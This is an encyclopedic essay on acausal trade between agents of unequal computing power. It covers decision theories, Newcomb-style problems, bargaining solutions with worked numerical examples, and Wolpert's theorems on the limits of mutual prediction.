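# Acausal trade between agents of unequal computing power

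## What is acausal trade, and what must each party know about the other?

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each party benefits the other because it predicts that the other does likewise. The parties send no messages and have no way to reward, punish or even observe each other. They might, for instance, live too far apart for any signal to travel between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, where Joshua Fox and others began a reference page on the subject in 2012. EA Forum's *Acausal trade*, a short encyclopedia entry, calls the idea "speculative", which is fair because the case for it consists of thought experiments, arguments and theorems about programs.

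In most descriptions of acausal trade, each party can work out what the other will do. But one agent may have far more computing power than the other. This stronger agent might model the weaker one in every detail, while the weaker one has only a rough idea of the stronger. Whether they can still strike a bargain depends on what each needs to know about the other, and a small game is the easiest place to start.

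### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

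Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, ranks acts by what they cause. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. The player's act can't cause the other to choose differently, so p is the same for both acts. Cooperating is then worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more, whatever p is. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, though they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

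Now suppose the players are two copies of the same deterministic program, and each knows this. Whatever one copy does, the other does too, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and the first is worth more. Neither copy needs to care about the other to see this. On this view, the causal calculation is wrong to hold p constant while the player's own act varies.

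The two agents' actions don't have to match every time. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will take the same action 90 percent of the time. Cooperating then yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, while defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75 percent.

### Newcomb's problem and the choice of a policy

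The same disagreement appears in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record has prepared two boxes, and a chooser can take both or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the choice can no longer change the contents, and nearly always leaves with $1,000, while someone who takes only the second box nearly always leaves with $1 million.

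Two rival theories recommend cooperating with a copy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), it should choose the output of its decision procedure that has the best consequences, counting every place where that procedure, or an accurate prediction of it, affects the outcome.

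The theories above usually have an agent choose a single act, but an agent can also choose a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation. The two approaches can give different answers in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so both causal and evidential reasoners refuse.

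Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first set out in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy does best according to its prior beliefs, those it held before it observed anything. This is attractive for acausal trade because a distant partner responds to what an agent would do, including in situations where keeping the bargain leaves the agent worse off.

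Choosing policies does not guarantee cooperation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an updateless version of causal decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy while the twin only shares it. To cooperate with the twin, the agent must also treat the twin's choice as logically linked to its own. Functional decision theory includes this link, but according to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a 2025 post, the theory as published takes account of which role an agent has received when copies end up in unequal positions, and updateless theory does not. An agent that knows it holds the better position may then see no reason to follow a rule it would have welcomed before the roles were assigned.

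Many decision theorists reject all of this. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers, 39 percent of the 1,071 who answered on Newcomb's problem favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, considers a version of the problem with transparent boxes and defends taking both, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, one-boxers end up richer only because the set-up favours people who choose irrationally. Non-causal theories are also incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. Dai's proposal assumes a "mathematical intuition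 subroutine" to supply such judgements.

An agent that accepts the causal argument has little reason to trade acausally, with one exception. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a causal reasoner about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewriting would cause both copies to cooperate. After the copying, it would see no reason to do so. For an agent that accepts the non-causal reasoning, it is unclear how far that reasoning extends beyond copies.

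### From copies to agents with different goals

The first step beyond exact copies is to consider agents who only reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter used the name "superrationality" for the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice. Anatol Rapoport had already argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard later explained the argument by comparing the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) quote Howard in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and remark that the appeal to similar minds is controversial. They instead assume that each agent has some ability to predict the other in advance. Under this assumption, similarity matters only as one way for the agents to predict each other.

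Two agents' choices can be linked even if the agents are built differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two programs running on separate computers in separate rooms, with no causal effect on each other. Each searches, up to a different limit, for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The first can never cooperate while the second defects, so it cannot sensibly treat the second's choice as independent of its own.

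The agents' goals can also differ, and trade depends on that difference. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies superrationality to a universe large enough to hold many civilisations that cannot reach one another. An agent that gives weight to the others' values makes it more likely that they give weight to its own. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that because these civilisations have different goals, all may do better if each pursues a mixture of everyone's goals. The 2017 series *Acausal trade* uses a simpler model, in which each agent is in a separate room. The agents never meet, each exists only with some probability, and each may give up some of what it wants to bring about what another wants.

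A toy case on LessWrong's page shows where the gain from trade comes from. Agent T values what it can make out of time, agent S values what it can make out of space, and each may find itself in a universe rich in the wrong resource. As an invented example, suppose each universe is equally likely to be rich in time or in space. The agent living there can use the plentiful resource to make 10 units of value for whichever agent prizes it or, if its own resource is scarce, use that to make 1 unit for itself. If each serves only itself, T can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 units. If each serves whichever agent its universe suits, T can expect 5 units from its own universe and 5 from S's, for a total of 10, and S does equally well. T must care about what happens in a place it will never see, but this is not exotic, since people care about distant strangers and the long dead.

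When T's universe turns out to be rich in space, T may be tempted to keep the 1 unit for itself and hope that S does its part anyway. The standard answer is that S, if it predicts well, has already taken this last-minute change of heart into account. This assumes that S is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with agents it predicts will cooperate with it, and only with those. If S instead helped everybody, T would gain by cheating.

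### Knowing a partner, and being worth its while

Each party to an acausal trade needs some reason to think the other exists, at least with some probability, and some idea of what the other wants. It must also expect the other's help to depend on what it does itself. LessWrong's page gives two conditions. The agents must be smart enough to predict each other's behaviour and to trade on the basis of those predictions; if one is too foolish to cooperate and the other can tell, neither will cooperate. They must also be close enough in power that the weaker can do something the stronger values enough to trade for.

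"Power" in the second condition could mean either wealth or computing power. An agent's wealth is what it can give: matter, energy, time, or control over some region that the other cares about. Its computing power determines what it can simulate. An agent can have a lot of one and very little of the other. For example, a slow-thinking civilisation might own a galaxy, while a very fast computer might own nothing but its own hardware. The second condition as stated concerns wealth, so a party with little computing power could easily satisfy it. A shortage of computing power makes the first condition harder to meet.

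Agents can also differ in proof power, meaning what their axioms let them prove. Barasz and colleagues work with Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and with a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that a program that always defects will defect, but it cannot prove that it contains no proof that the program cooperates. Proving that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do. The stronger system immediately proves that no such proof exists. An agent limited to the weaker axioms would never find this result, however fast its machine, while a slow agent with the extra axiom could find it easily. Speed still matters for proofs that do exist, because it determines an agent's proof budget, the greatest length of proof that it can search for before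 it must act.

### Three ways to predict an agent

The most direct way to predict another agent is to simulate it, which means running its decision procedure, or an exact copy of it, to see what it does. This takes the other agent's code and enough computing power to run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can choose to give up some of its payoff to simulate another. Two agents who each try to simulate the other run into an infinite regress.

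An agent can also use the other's code without running it, by looking for a proof of what the code will output. Similarly, one can prove that a program never prints a negative number without trying every input. Barasz and colleagues show that agents using this method can cooperate even when they are written in different languages and, within limits, use different axioms.

A coarse model is a description of an agent, or of a whole class of agents, that leaves out most detail and still predicts the behaviour that matters. Howard's two students are one example, and the everyday knowledge that other people have needs and plans much like one's own is another. Such a model takes little computation and can be built without seeing anyone's code, but it may leave out the one detail a trader needs. For example, knowing only that an agent is a competent reasoner does not settle whether it would cooperate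 with its copy, because competent reasoners disagree about Newcomb's problem.

The two parties can use different methods. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy. The agent has only a coarse model of the programmers. But if it knows how accurate they are, and that they will cooperate when they expect cooperation, the earlier calculation applies, and cooperating is worth 1.8 to the agent while defecting is worth 1.2. The example assumes the programmers' good faith. In a trade between strangers, the weaker party would need some reason to believe that the other was acting in good faith.

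## What could a weaker agent offer a stronger one, and on what terms?

On the usual account, acausal trade requires the parties to be close enough in power that the weaker can do something worthwhile for the stronger. Even an agent with very little power can meet this condition, because it only has to do one thing that the stronger agent values more than whatever the stronger agent gives in return. This assumes for now that both parties act in good faith and that each can work out what the other would do.

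### Comparative advantage without contact

Economists explain trade between rich and poor countries by comparative advantage. A country that makes everything less efficiently than its neighbour can still gain by specialising in the goods for which it gives up the least other production, while the neighbour concentrates on the rest. In an acausal trade no goods can move between the parties, so they exchange services instead, each using some of its own resources, where it is, to further the other's goal. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes a similar exchange between people with different moral views, who trade so that both feel the world is a better place.

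A weaker agent can offer to act in a region that the stronger one cannot reach. Even an agent that owns a hundred galaxies can do nothing in such a region, so whoever lives there is the only possible supplier of anything the stronger agent wants done there. A poor country lacks this advantage when it trades with a rich one, because the rich country could usually make the same goods itself, at some cost.

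A weaker agent can offer a stronger one something only if the stronger agent's goal can be served from a distance. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* compares how well different goals meet this condition. The ideal case is an agent that likes staples and another that likes green objects, since each can make green staples with almost no loss to its own goal. An agent that cares about a total is easy to serve, because any extra amount helps, wherever it is. Trade is almost impossible when a goal depends on an average, since extra copies of the desired object can do harm. Some goals also require connections that are impossible at a distance. For example, an agent that wants a network in which every node knows every other node's name gains nothing from a second network elsewhere.

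*When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2025) shows that even in a standard economic model of ordinary trade, a country does better with no trade than with free and costless trade if its partner is unproductive enough. The model describes markets, in which nobody bargains on behalf of the whole country, whereas a party to a bargain can refuse terms that would leave it worse off.

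### A worked bargain

Suppose the weaker agent has 1 unit of some resource and the stronger has 100. A unit yields 1 if spent on its owner's goal or 3 if spent on the other agent's, perhaps because each lives among materials that suit the other. The weaker agent spends its unit on the stronger's goal, and the stronger spends x units on the weaker's. The weaker loses 1 and receives 3x, for a gain of 3x − 1. The stronger loses x and receives 3, for a gain of 3 − x. Both gain if x is between 1/3 and 3.

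The weaker agent need not be especially good at serving the stronger agent's goal for both to gain from a trade. Suppose a unit spent on an agent's own goal is worth 1 to that agent, a unit the weaker spends on the stronger's goal is worth a to the stronger, and a unit the stronger spends on the weaker's goal is worth b to the weaker. If the stronger spends x units for each unit from the weaker, both gain when x is between 1/b and a, which is possible whenever ab is greater than 1. For example, if a is only 1/2 and b is 3, both gain at any x between 1/3 and 1/2.

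The parties need some way to choose a value of x within the range. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. Here the product is

(3x − 1)(3 − x) = −3x² + 10x − 3,

which is greatest at x = 5/3. The weaker agent gains 4 and the stronger gains 4/3. These numbers do not mean that the weaker gets the better deal, because the two goals have no common unit. Each party gets half of the most it could gain without making the other worse off, which is 8 for the weaker and 8/3 for the stronger.

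The stronger agent's 100 units do not affect the result. One of the axioms behind Nash's rule is that removing outcomes nobody would have chosen should not change the result, and having 100 units, or 1,000, only adds outcomes in which the stronger agent gives away more than it gets back. The size of its holdings would matter only if it had less than 5/3 units to give. With just 1 unit, for example, it could do no better than give that unit, and each party would gain 2. The weaker agent is therefore better off with a much stronger partner than with an equal.

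### The cost of modelling the weaker agent

Computing power matters because an agent must use resources to work out what the other party wants and would do. Suppose the stronger agent models the weaker using resources that would otherwise have yielded m to its own goal. Its gain falls to 3 − x − m, so x must now lie between 1/3 and 3 − m. This range shrinks as m rises, and once m reaches 8/3, no value of x benefits both agents.

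Within the range, Nash's rule sets x = 5/3 − m/2. The weaker agent then gains 4 − 3m/2 and the stronger gains 4/3 − m/2. If m is 1, the stronger agent gives 7/6 units, the weaker gains 5/2 and the stronger gains 5/6. The stronger agent does the modelling but gives m/2 fewer units than it would if m were zero, so the weaker agent in effect bears half the burden.

Spending 8/3 would use less than 3 percent of what the stronger agent owns. It could easily spend more, but it has no reason to, because the weaker agent's single unit limits the value of the trade. A small agent that is complicated to model is therefore in the worst position. Shared norms might help it by letting the stronger agent model a whole class of agents at once.

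If the stronger agent models first and only then settles on x, it has already incurred m, and Nash's rule again gives x = 5/3. Its overall gain is then 4/3 − m. An agent that foresees this will not begin modelling if m is above 4/3, even though terms that benefit both agents exist for m up to 8/3. The agents avoid this problem if they settle x as part of a policy that takes m into account from the start.

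### Partners who may not exist or may not comply

Neither party can check that the other exists. Let p be the stronger agent's probability that the weaker exists and keeps its side, and let q be the weaker's probability that the stronger does. Each gives up its own resources for certain and receives the other's help only with that probability. The stronger's expected gain is 3p − x − m, and the weaker's is 3qx − 1. Both are positive if

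1/(3q) < x < 3p − m.

With no modelling cost, such an x exists only if pq is greater than 1/9. If both probabilities are 1/2, x must lie between 2/3 and 3/2, and Nash's rule gives x = 13/12. The weaker agent's expected gain falls from 4 to 5/8, and the stronger agent's falls from 4/3 to 5/12. The highest modelling cost at which they can trade falls from 8/3 to 5/6.

When modelling uses no resources, only the product pq matters, so one party's confidence can make up for the other's doubt. If the stronger agent were certain that the weaker one existed and would comply, they could trade as long as the weaker put the probability of the stronger existing and complying above 1/9. The stronger agent may also be able to raise its own confidence by modelling the weaker one. Raising p from 1/2 to 1 adds 3/2 to the most it would give, so modelling that achieved this would be worthwhile if it used up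 less than 3/2. But modelling can only show what a partner would do if it existed, not that it exists.

Armstrong's series adds that an agent must also consider what its partners believe about it. An agent may correctly conclude that a certain kind of partner is common, but according to *Acausal trade*, it is likely to have difficulty trading if those partners conclude that agents like it are rare. Agents with simple or widely shared goals have an advantage because others can more easily guess that they exist. A weak agent of a common kind may therefore be easier to anticipate than a powerful one with unusual goals.

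The series also describes a "double decrease". When an agent thinks a partner is less likely to exist, it expects less help and so offers less, which gives the partner less reason to help. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reproduces the effect with two kinds of agent that have equal resources. Each goal benefits by the square root of what an agent spends on it. If each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to be of either kind, trade leaves both about 41 percent better off than they would be without it. If each thinks the chance that another agent is of the other kind is one in four, the gain under Treutlein's formula is only about 5 percent. The size of the drop depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the same change in belief lowers the gain from about 93 percent to about 30 percent.

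### What changes when returns diminish

The worked bargain assumes linear utilities, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that each agent cares about the total amount of what it values, wherever that is, but values each addition less than the last. The weaker agent still gains whenever 3x exceeds 1, and the stronger whenever x is less than 3, so the range of x that benefits both stays the same, though the exact terms may change. If the weaker agent's utility is the logarithm of its total, while the stronger's remains linear, Nash's rule gives about 1.28 units instead of 1.67, because the weaker agent values the first few units so highly that it settles for less.

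The probability condition depends on the goal being linear. For a goal that adds up amounts, a one-in-ten chance of ten partners is as good as one certain partner. *Acausal trade* notes that this can be far from true when returns diminish.

The stronger agent's wealth matters once returns diminish separately in each place. Suppose its utility is the square root of what its goal receives at home plus the square root of what that goal receives in the weaker agent's region. Its hundredth unit at home is worth very little, while the first contributions in a region it cannot reach are worth a lot. It would trade up to almost 32 units for the weaker agent's one, and under Nash's rule it would trade about 16. In this case inequality makes the weaker agent's help more valuable.

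In an example from Treutlein's paper, adapted from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and values them linearly, while Bob has 5 and gets diminishing returns in each place. If each serves only their own goal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. Under Nash's rule, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice's, which raises her utility to about 11.3 and his to about 3.84. Bob, the poorer party, gives more than he receives because a little spending in Alice's region helps him a lot. Alice's wealth doesn't affect the terms, since her gain depends only on what she gives and receives.

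### Agreements made before an agent knows its position

All of these bargains start from what each agent already has. The terms would be very different if the agents had settled them before learning which of them would be stronger. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely to become the weaker or the stronger one, and cares about whichever goal it will turn out to have. Without an agreement, it can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 100 = 50.5. If both agents give everything, the weaker ends up with 300 and the stronger with 3, for an expected value of 151.5. The best agreement in advance therefore requires the stronger agent to give away everything it has.

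The introduction to *Acausal trade* deliberately leaves such agreements out. It assumes that an agent owes nothing to another goal just because it might have had that goal instead. Armstrong warns that dropping this assumption could radically alter acausal trade, and might reduce it to every agent maximising one universal utility function. The title of a later post in the series likens these deals to "selling non-existence insurance too late". The comparison fits a stronger agent that already knows its position, because it would be insuring against a misfortune it knows it has escaped. The agents would also need the same prior beliefs about who might exist, and it is unclear why strangers would have them.

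An agent that follows updateless decision theory might still honour the agreement. Treutlein doubts that this removes the need for each party to gain. Even an updateless agent has prior beliefs, and it will join only if it expects to gain from the trade according to them. How much the stronger agent gives may then depend on how early those beliefs date from.

### Rival rules for dividing the gains

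Since the parties cannot discuss terms, they must arrive at the same division separately. The fullest discussion of how they might do this is in work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for superrational cooperation between distant civilisations. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. Treutlein proves that under certain conditions agents who use different weights miss out on gains. For example, suppose one agent would trade two units of the first goal for one of the second, and another would trade them one for one. By each shifting their efforts slightly, they could achieve more of both goals.

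This leaves open what the weights should be. Oesterheld suggests scaling each utility function by its variance, so that no party counts for more merely because its utilities vary more widely. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than if it had not cooperated. For example, suppose one player can give up 1 to benefit the other by 3, while the other has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utilities have the same variance, so under this rule the first player should make the sacrifice, even though it gains nothing.

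In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong looked for a bargaining rule that takes account of power, using the example of a galactic republic bargaining with a slug that may own one leaf. If the rule put their utilities on a common scale, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's output would go to the slug, and the republic would never agree. Armstrong criticises Nash's rule for having no concept of relative power, and its formula does ignore who produces the gains. But an agent with nothing to give can offer its partner no gain, so in a two-party bargain like the one above it would get nothing under Nash's rule either.

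Armstrong's alternative, the mutual worth solution, scales each agent's utility so that no trade is 0 and controlling the other agent's decisions is 1, then maximises the sum. In the worked bargain, control over the stronger agent would be worth 300 to the weaker, and control over the weaker would be worth 3 to the stronger. The weaker agent's utility therefore gets a hundredth of the weight of the stronger's, and under this rule the weaker agent gives up its unit and gets nothing in return.

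Armstrong accepts that an agent may sometimes lose, because one that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect larger gains on other occasions. As a commenter on the post replied, most agents should know roughly how they compare with others, and a weak agent that knows it is weak cannot count on those gains. Armstrong also mentions a version that allows only deals in which nobody loses. In the worked bargain, the weaker agent neither gains nor loses under this version.

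The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same scaling but gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. If that maximum includes everything the other party could possibly give, the weaker agent's maximum is enormous and the rule gives it nearly all the gains. If it includes only what the other party would accept, the result is the same as Nash's. Armstrong's later series uses a simpler rule that gives both parties equal gains, each measured on its own scale.

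A bargain can also weight each agent's gains by its power. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), an essay on evidential cooperation, says that a cooperative rule should benefit each value system in proportion to how prevalent and powerful its proponents are. Elsewhere the essay aims for equal gains from trade, and it does not reconcile the two. One way to apply the first idea is to give each agent's gain in Nash's product an exponent proportional to that agent's resources.

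The table applies the rules to the worked bargain, with no modelling cost and no doubt about the partner.

| Rule | Units the stronger gives | Weaker's gain | Stronger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.67 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Nash, weighted by resources | 0.36 | 0.08 | 2.64 |
| Equal gains | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, counting all the other could give | 2.92 | 7.77 | 0.08 |
| Mutual worth | 0 | −1 | 3 |
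| Mutual worth, no losses allowed | 0.33 | 0 | 2.67 |

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses another option, where the parties maximise their total money and split the surplus equally. Separated agents cannot use it directly, because they cannot send each other money to even out the shares. All these rules also depend on what would happen without an agreement, and a party might make threats to shift that outcome in its favour.

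Treutlein favours Nash's bargaining solution as the one strangers are most likely to find independently, because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms. In support, Treutlein reports that searches for it turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but acknowledges that Nash's fame and head start may have contributed. This is evidence about human economists, so it is only weak evidence about minds elsewhere in the universe.

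Gloor identifies another obstacle, called "superrationalizing". An agent adopts a rule that happens to favour it and assumes that others will do the same, although its reasons apply only to its own situation. For instance, a strong agent might decide that power should count, while a weak one decides that it should not. If the strong agent then followed the mutual worth rule while the weak one expected Nash's rule, the weak one would give up its unit and get nothing back.

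A good two-party bargain also doesn't guarantee a weak agent a place in a larger group. Treutlein gives an example with three players, each of whom gets 3 alone. The first two can help each other a great deal and can also help the third, who can do little for them. Nash's rule gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67. But the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have good reason to exclude the third. The stronger agent in the worked bargain didn't face this choice, because it had plenty of resources and could treat each trade separately. When helping a weak agent means doing less for a better partner, the weak agent has to contribute more than the others give up by including it. Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across places, there is always a division that no group would want to leave. In the example, one such division gives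 the first two players 5 each and the third the 3 it could have made alone.

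## Can two agents each predict the other?

In the worked bargain, each agent could find out what the other would do. If both try to do this by simulating each other, neither gets an answer. Other methods of prediction avoid this problem but have their own limits.

### Why mutual simulation never finishes

Suppose A decides what to do by running B's program until it produces an output, and B decides by running A's program in the same way. When A starts B's program, that program starts A's, which starts B's again, and so on without end:

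A(B(A(B(A(…)))))

Every program in the series is waiting for the one inside it, so none of them ever produces an output.

Counting steps leads to the same conclusion. To run B to completion, A must carry out all of B's steps and then at least one more to act on the result. If A takes a steps and B takes b, then a ≥ b + 1. If B also runs A to completion, then b ≥ a + 1. Together these give a ≥ a + 2, which is impossible for any finite number.

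A faster machine doesn't help, because it only runs the same number of steps sooner. It also doesn't matter which agent acts first, since the argument is about how much computation each agent does, not when. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single machine with a time limit, which cannot simulate itself within that limit. The same is true of any device with finite resources, such as a circuit of fixed depth, as long as simulating a process takes more work than running it.

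One-way simulation avoids this problem. If B relies on a coarse model of A and decides within 100 steps, then A, with 1,000 steps available, can run B and still have time to act, but B cannot do the same to A.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can work with a complete description of itself. Length therefore need not prevent two agents from predicting each other, even though A's program would have to contain B's, which would have to contain A's. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses the theorem to prove that a computer could simulate the whole universe around it, itself included, if that universe is computable and the computer can run any program.

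A computer cannot finish calculating the complete state of its universe at a given moment until after that moment. If it finished calculating the state at noon by noon, its memory at noon would hold a description of that same memory and of everything outside it, and this description would be longer than the memory's contents. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer waits until the chosen moment, records its own state, and then works out from a copy of the starting conditions what the rest of the universe was doing. This would not help an agent simulating a partner that is simulating it, because the agent would learn what both had done only after acting.

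The running-time argument applies only to simulation. Agents can avoid the regress by reasoning about each other's code without running it. For that reason, *acausal normalcy*, an essay on norms among distant civilisations, recommends formal arguments over simulation.

### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a more general result that applies to any method. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, an "inference device" has a setup, which is how someone has prepared it, including the question it is to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Formally, the device is a pair of functions on histories, where X gives the setup and Y gives the conclusion. The conclusion must be yes in some histories and no in others.

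A device "infers" a fact if, for each value the fact could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the fact have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history in which the device has that setup. To infer another device is to infer its conclusion. Since a conclusion can only be yes or no, A infers B if it has two setups:

- one under which its answer always matches B's, so that it correctly answers "does B say yes?"
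- one under which its answer is always the opposite of B's, so that it correctly answers "does B say no?"

Two devices are "distinguishable" if they can be set up independently, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Suppose two such devices, A and B, could. Then A has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "does B say yes?", which makes A's answer match B's. B has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "does A say no?", which makes B's answer the opposite of A's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. In that history the two answers are both the same and different, which is a contradiction.

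Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid of particles, simplified in the table below. Each row is one of A's setups, each column is one of B's, and each cell shows whether their answers match.

| | B's setup 1 | B's setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's setup 1** | Same | Same |
| **A's setup 2** | Opposite | Opposite |

Here A infers B, because one row contains only "same" and another only "opposite". For B to infer A as well, one column would have to contain only "same" and another only "opposite". This is impossible in a table of any size, because the row of "same" would cross the column of "opposite" at a cell that cannot be both.

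### How far the theorem reaches

The proof uses no facts about physics or computing. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the theorem holds even in a finite, classical universe without chaos or quantum effects. It also holds for agents that can compute things no ordinary computer can, or send signals faster than light. It would apply even to an infinitely fast machine, which might escape the running-time argument. The definitions don't involve time, so the theorem also covers a "prediction" made after the event.

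The definition of inference also places few limits on how a device gets its answers. A device counts as inferring something even if it is right by accident, as long as some setup guarantees that it is right. It doesn't have to observe its target. Anything an agent knows for certain beforehand narrows the set of possible histories, so the theorem can also cover agents who will never meet and know each other only through general facts.

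At most one device in a distinguishable set can infer all the others, because two such devices would have to infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert suggests that a device has "free will" if how other devices are prepared never restricts how it can be prepared. On this reading, at most one device with free will can infer all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls this result and a related one a "monotheism theorem".

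Even so, agents do not always form a ranking with the best predictor at the top. Wolpert shows that three devices can infer one another in a circle, even though each pair is distinguishable. Suppose A answers questions about B, B about C, and C about A, and each can either match or reverse the answer of the device it is asked about. The circle is consistent if the number of devices that reverse is always zero or two. Any two devices can still have any combination of setups, but those setups determine the third device's setup. If all three could reverse at once, A's answer would have to be its own opposite.

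The theorem also does not determine which of two agents can predict the other. An agent that predicts by simulation must be able to run more steps than the agent it simulates. If it predicts by other means, a slow agent with the right information about a fast one might be the better predictor.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method of defeating a predictor by constructing something that does the opposite of what it predicts. The best-known use in computer science is Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. Many programs are still easy to check. Similarly, a predictor that cannot correctly predict every possible agent may still predict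 most of them.

The same method shows that no device can infer itself. If someone asks a device "will you answer no?", both possible answers are wrong. Wolpert takes this to refute one reading of Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect could know the entire future. Even in a deterministic universe, an intellect inside it could not reliably answer every question about what would happen. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* traces the limit on self-simulation to a 1969 theorem by F. W. Lawvere. The theorem covers many arguments of this type, all of which depend on an operation that changes every value, such as swapping yes and no.

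Some agents have good reason to do the opposite of what others predict. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. They cannot both be perfect predictors, because then both would win every round, and only one player can win each round.

In a trade, by contrast, each agent wants the other to be able to predict that it will cooperate. Let "yes" mean cooperating, and suppose A and B are distinguishable devices whose answers are related as follows.

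| | B asks "does A say yes?" | B asks "does A say no?" |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks "does B say yes?"** | Same | Same |
| **A asks "does B say no?"** | Same | Opposite |

Each device is always right when it is set to answer whether the other's output is yes. When it is set to answer whether the other's output is no, it is right only if the other is set to answer the same question about it. Neither device therefore infers the other, but each is guaranteed a correct answer to the first question, which is the one a trader most needs answered.

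An agent A could reliably answer "does B say yes?" but not "does B say no?", even though the second answer is just the reverse of the first. This is because B is trying to predict A's answer, so when A reverses its answer, what B has to predict also changes. The theorem therefore rules out both agents having a general ability to predict each other, but it allows them to predict each other correctly in a particular case.

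Consistency alone doesn't produce cooperation. If each agent asks whether the other says yes, their answers match, but they could both cooperate or both defect, so they still need some way to reach cooperation.

### Predictions that are only probably right

Agents can trade acausally without being certain of what the other will do. In the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) require only that the agents predict each other "sufficiently accurately". In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, predictions that were right more than 75 percent of the time were enough.

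To study such cases, Wolpert gives each history a probability and measures accuracy on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right. A device that is right with probability r on a question scores 2r − 1. Its accuracy in inferring another device is its average score on the two questions, using the best setup for each.

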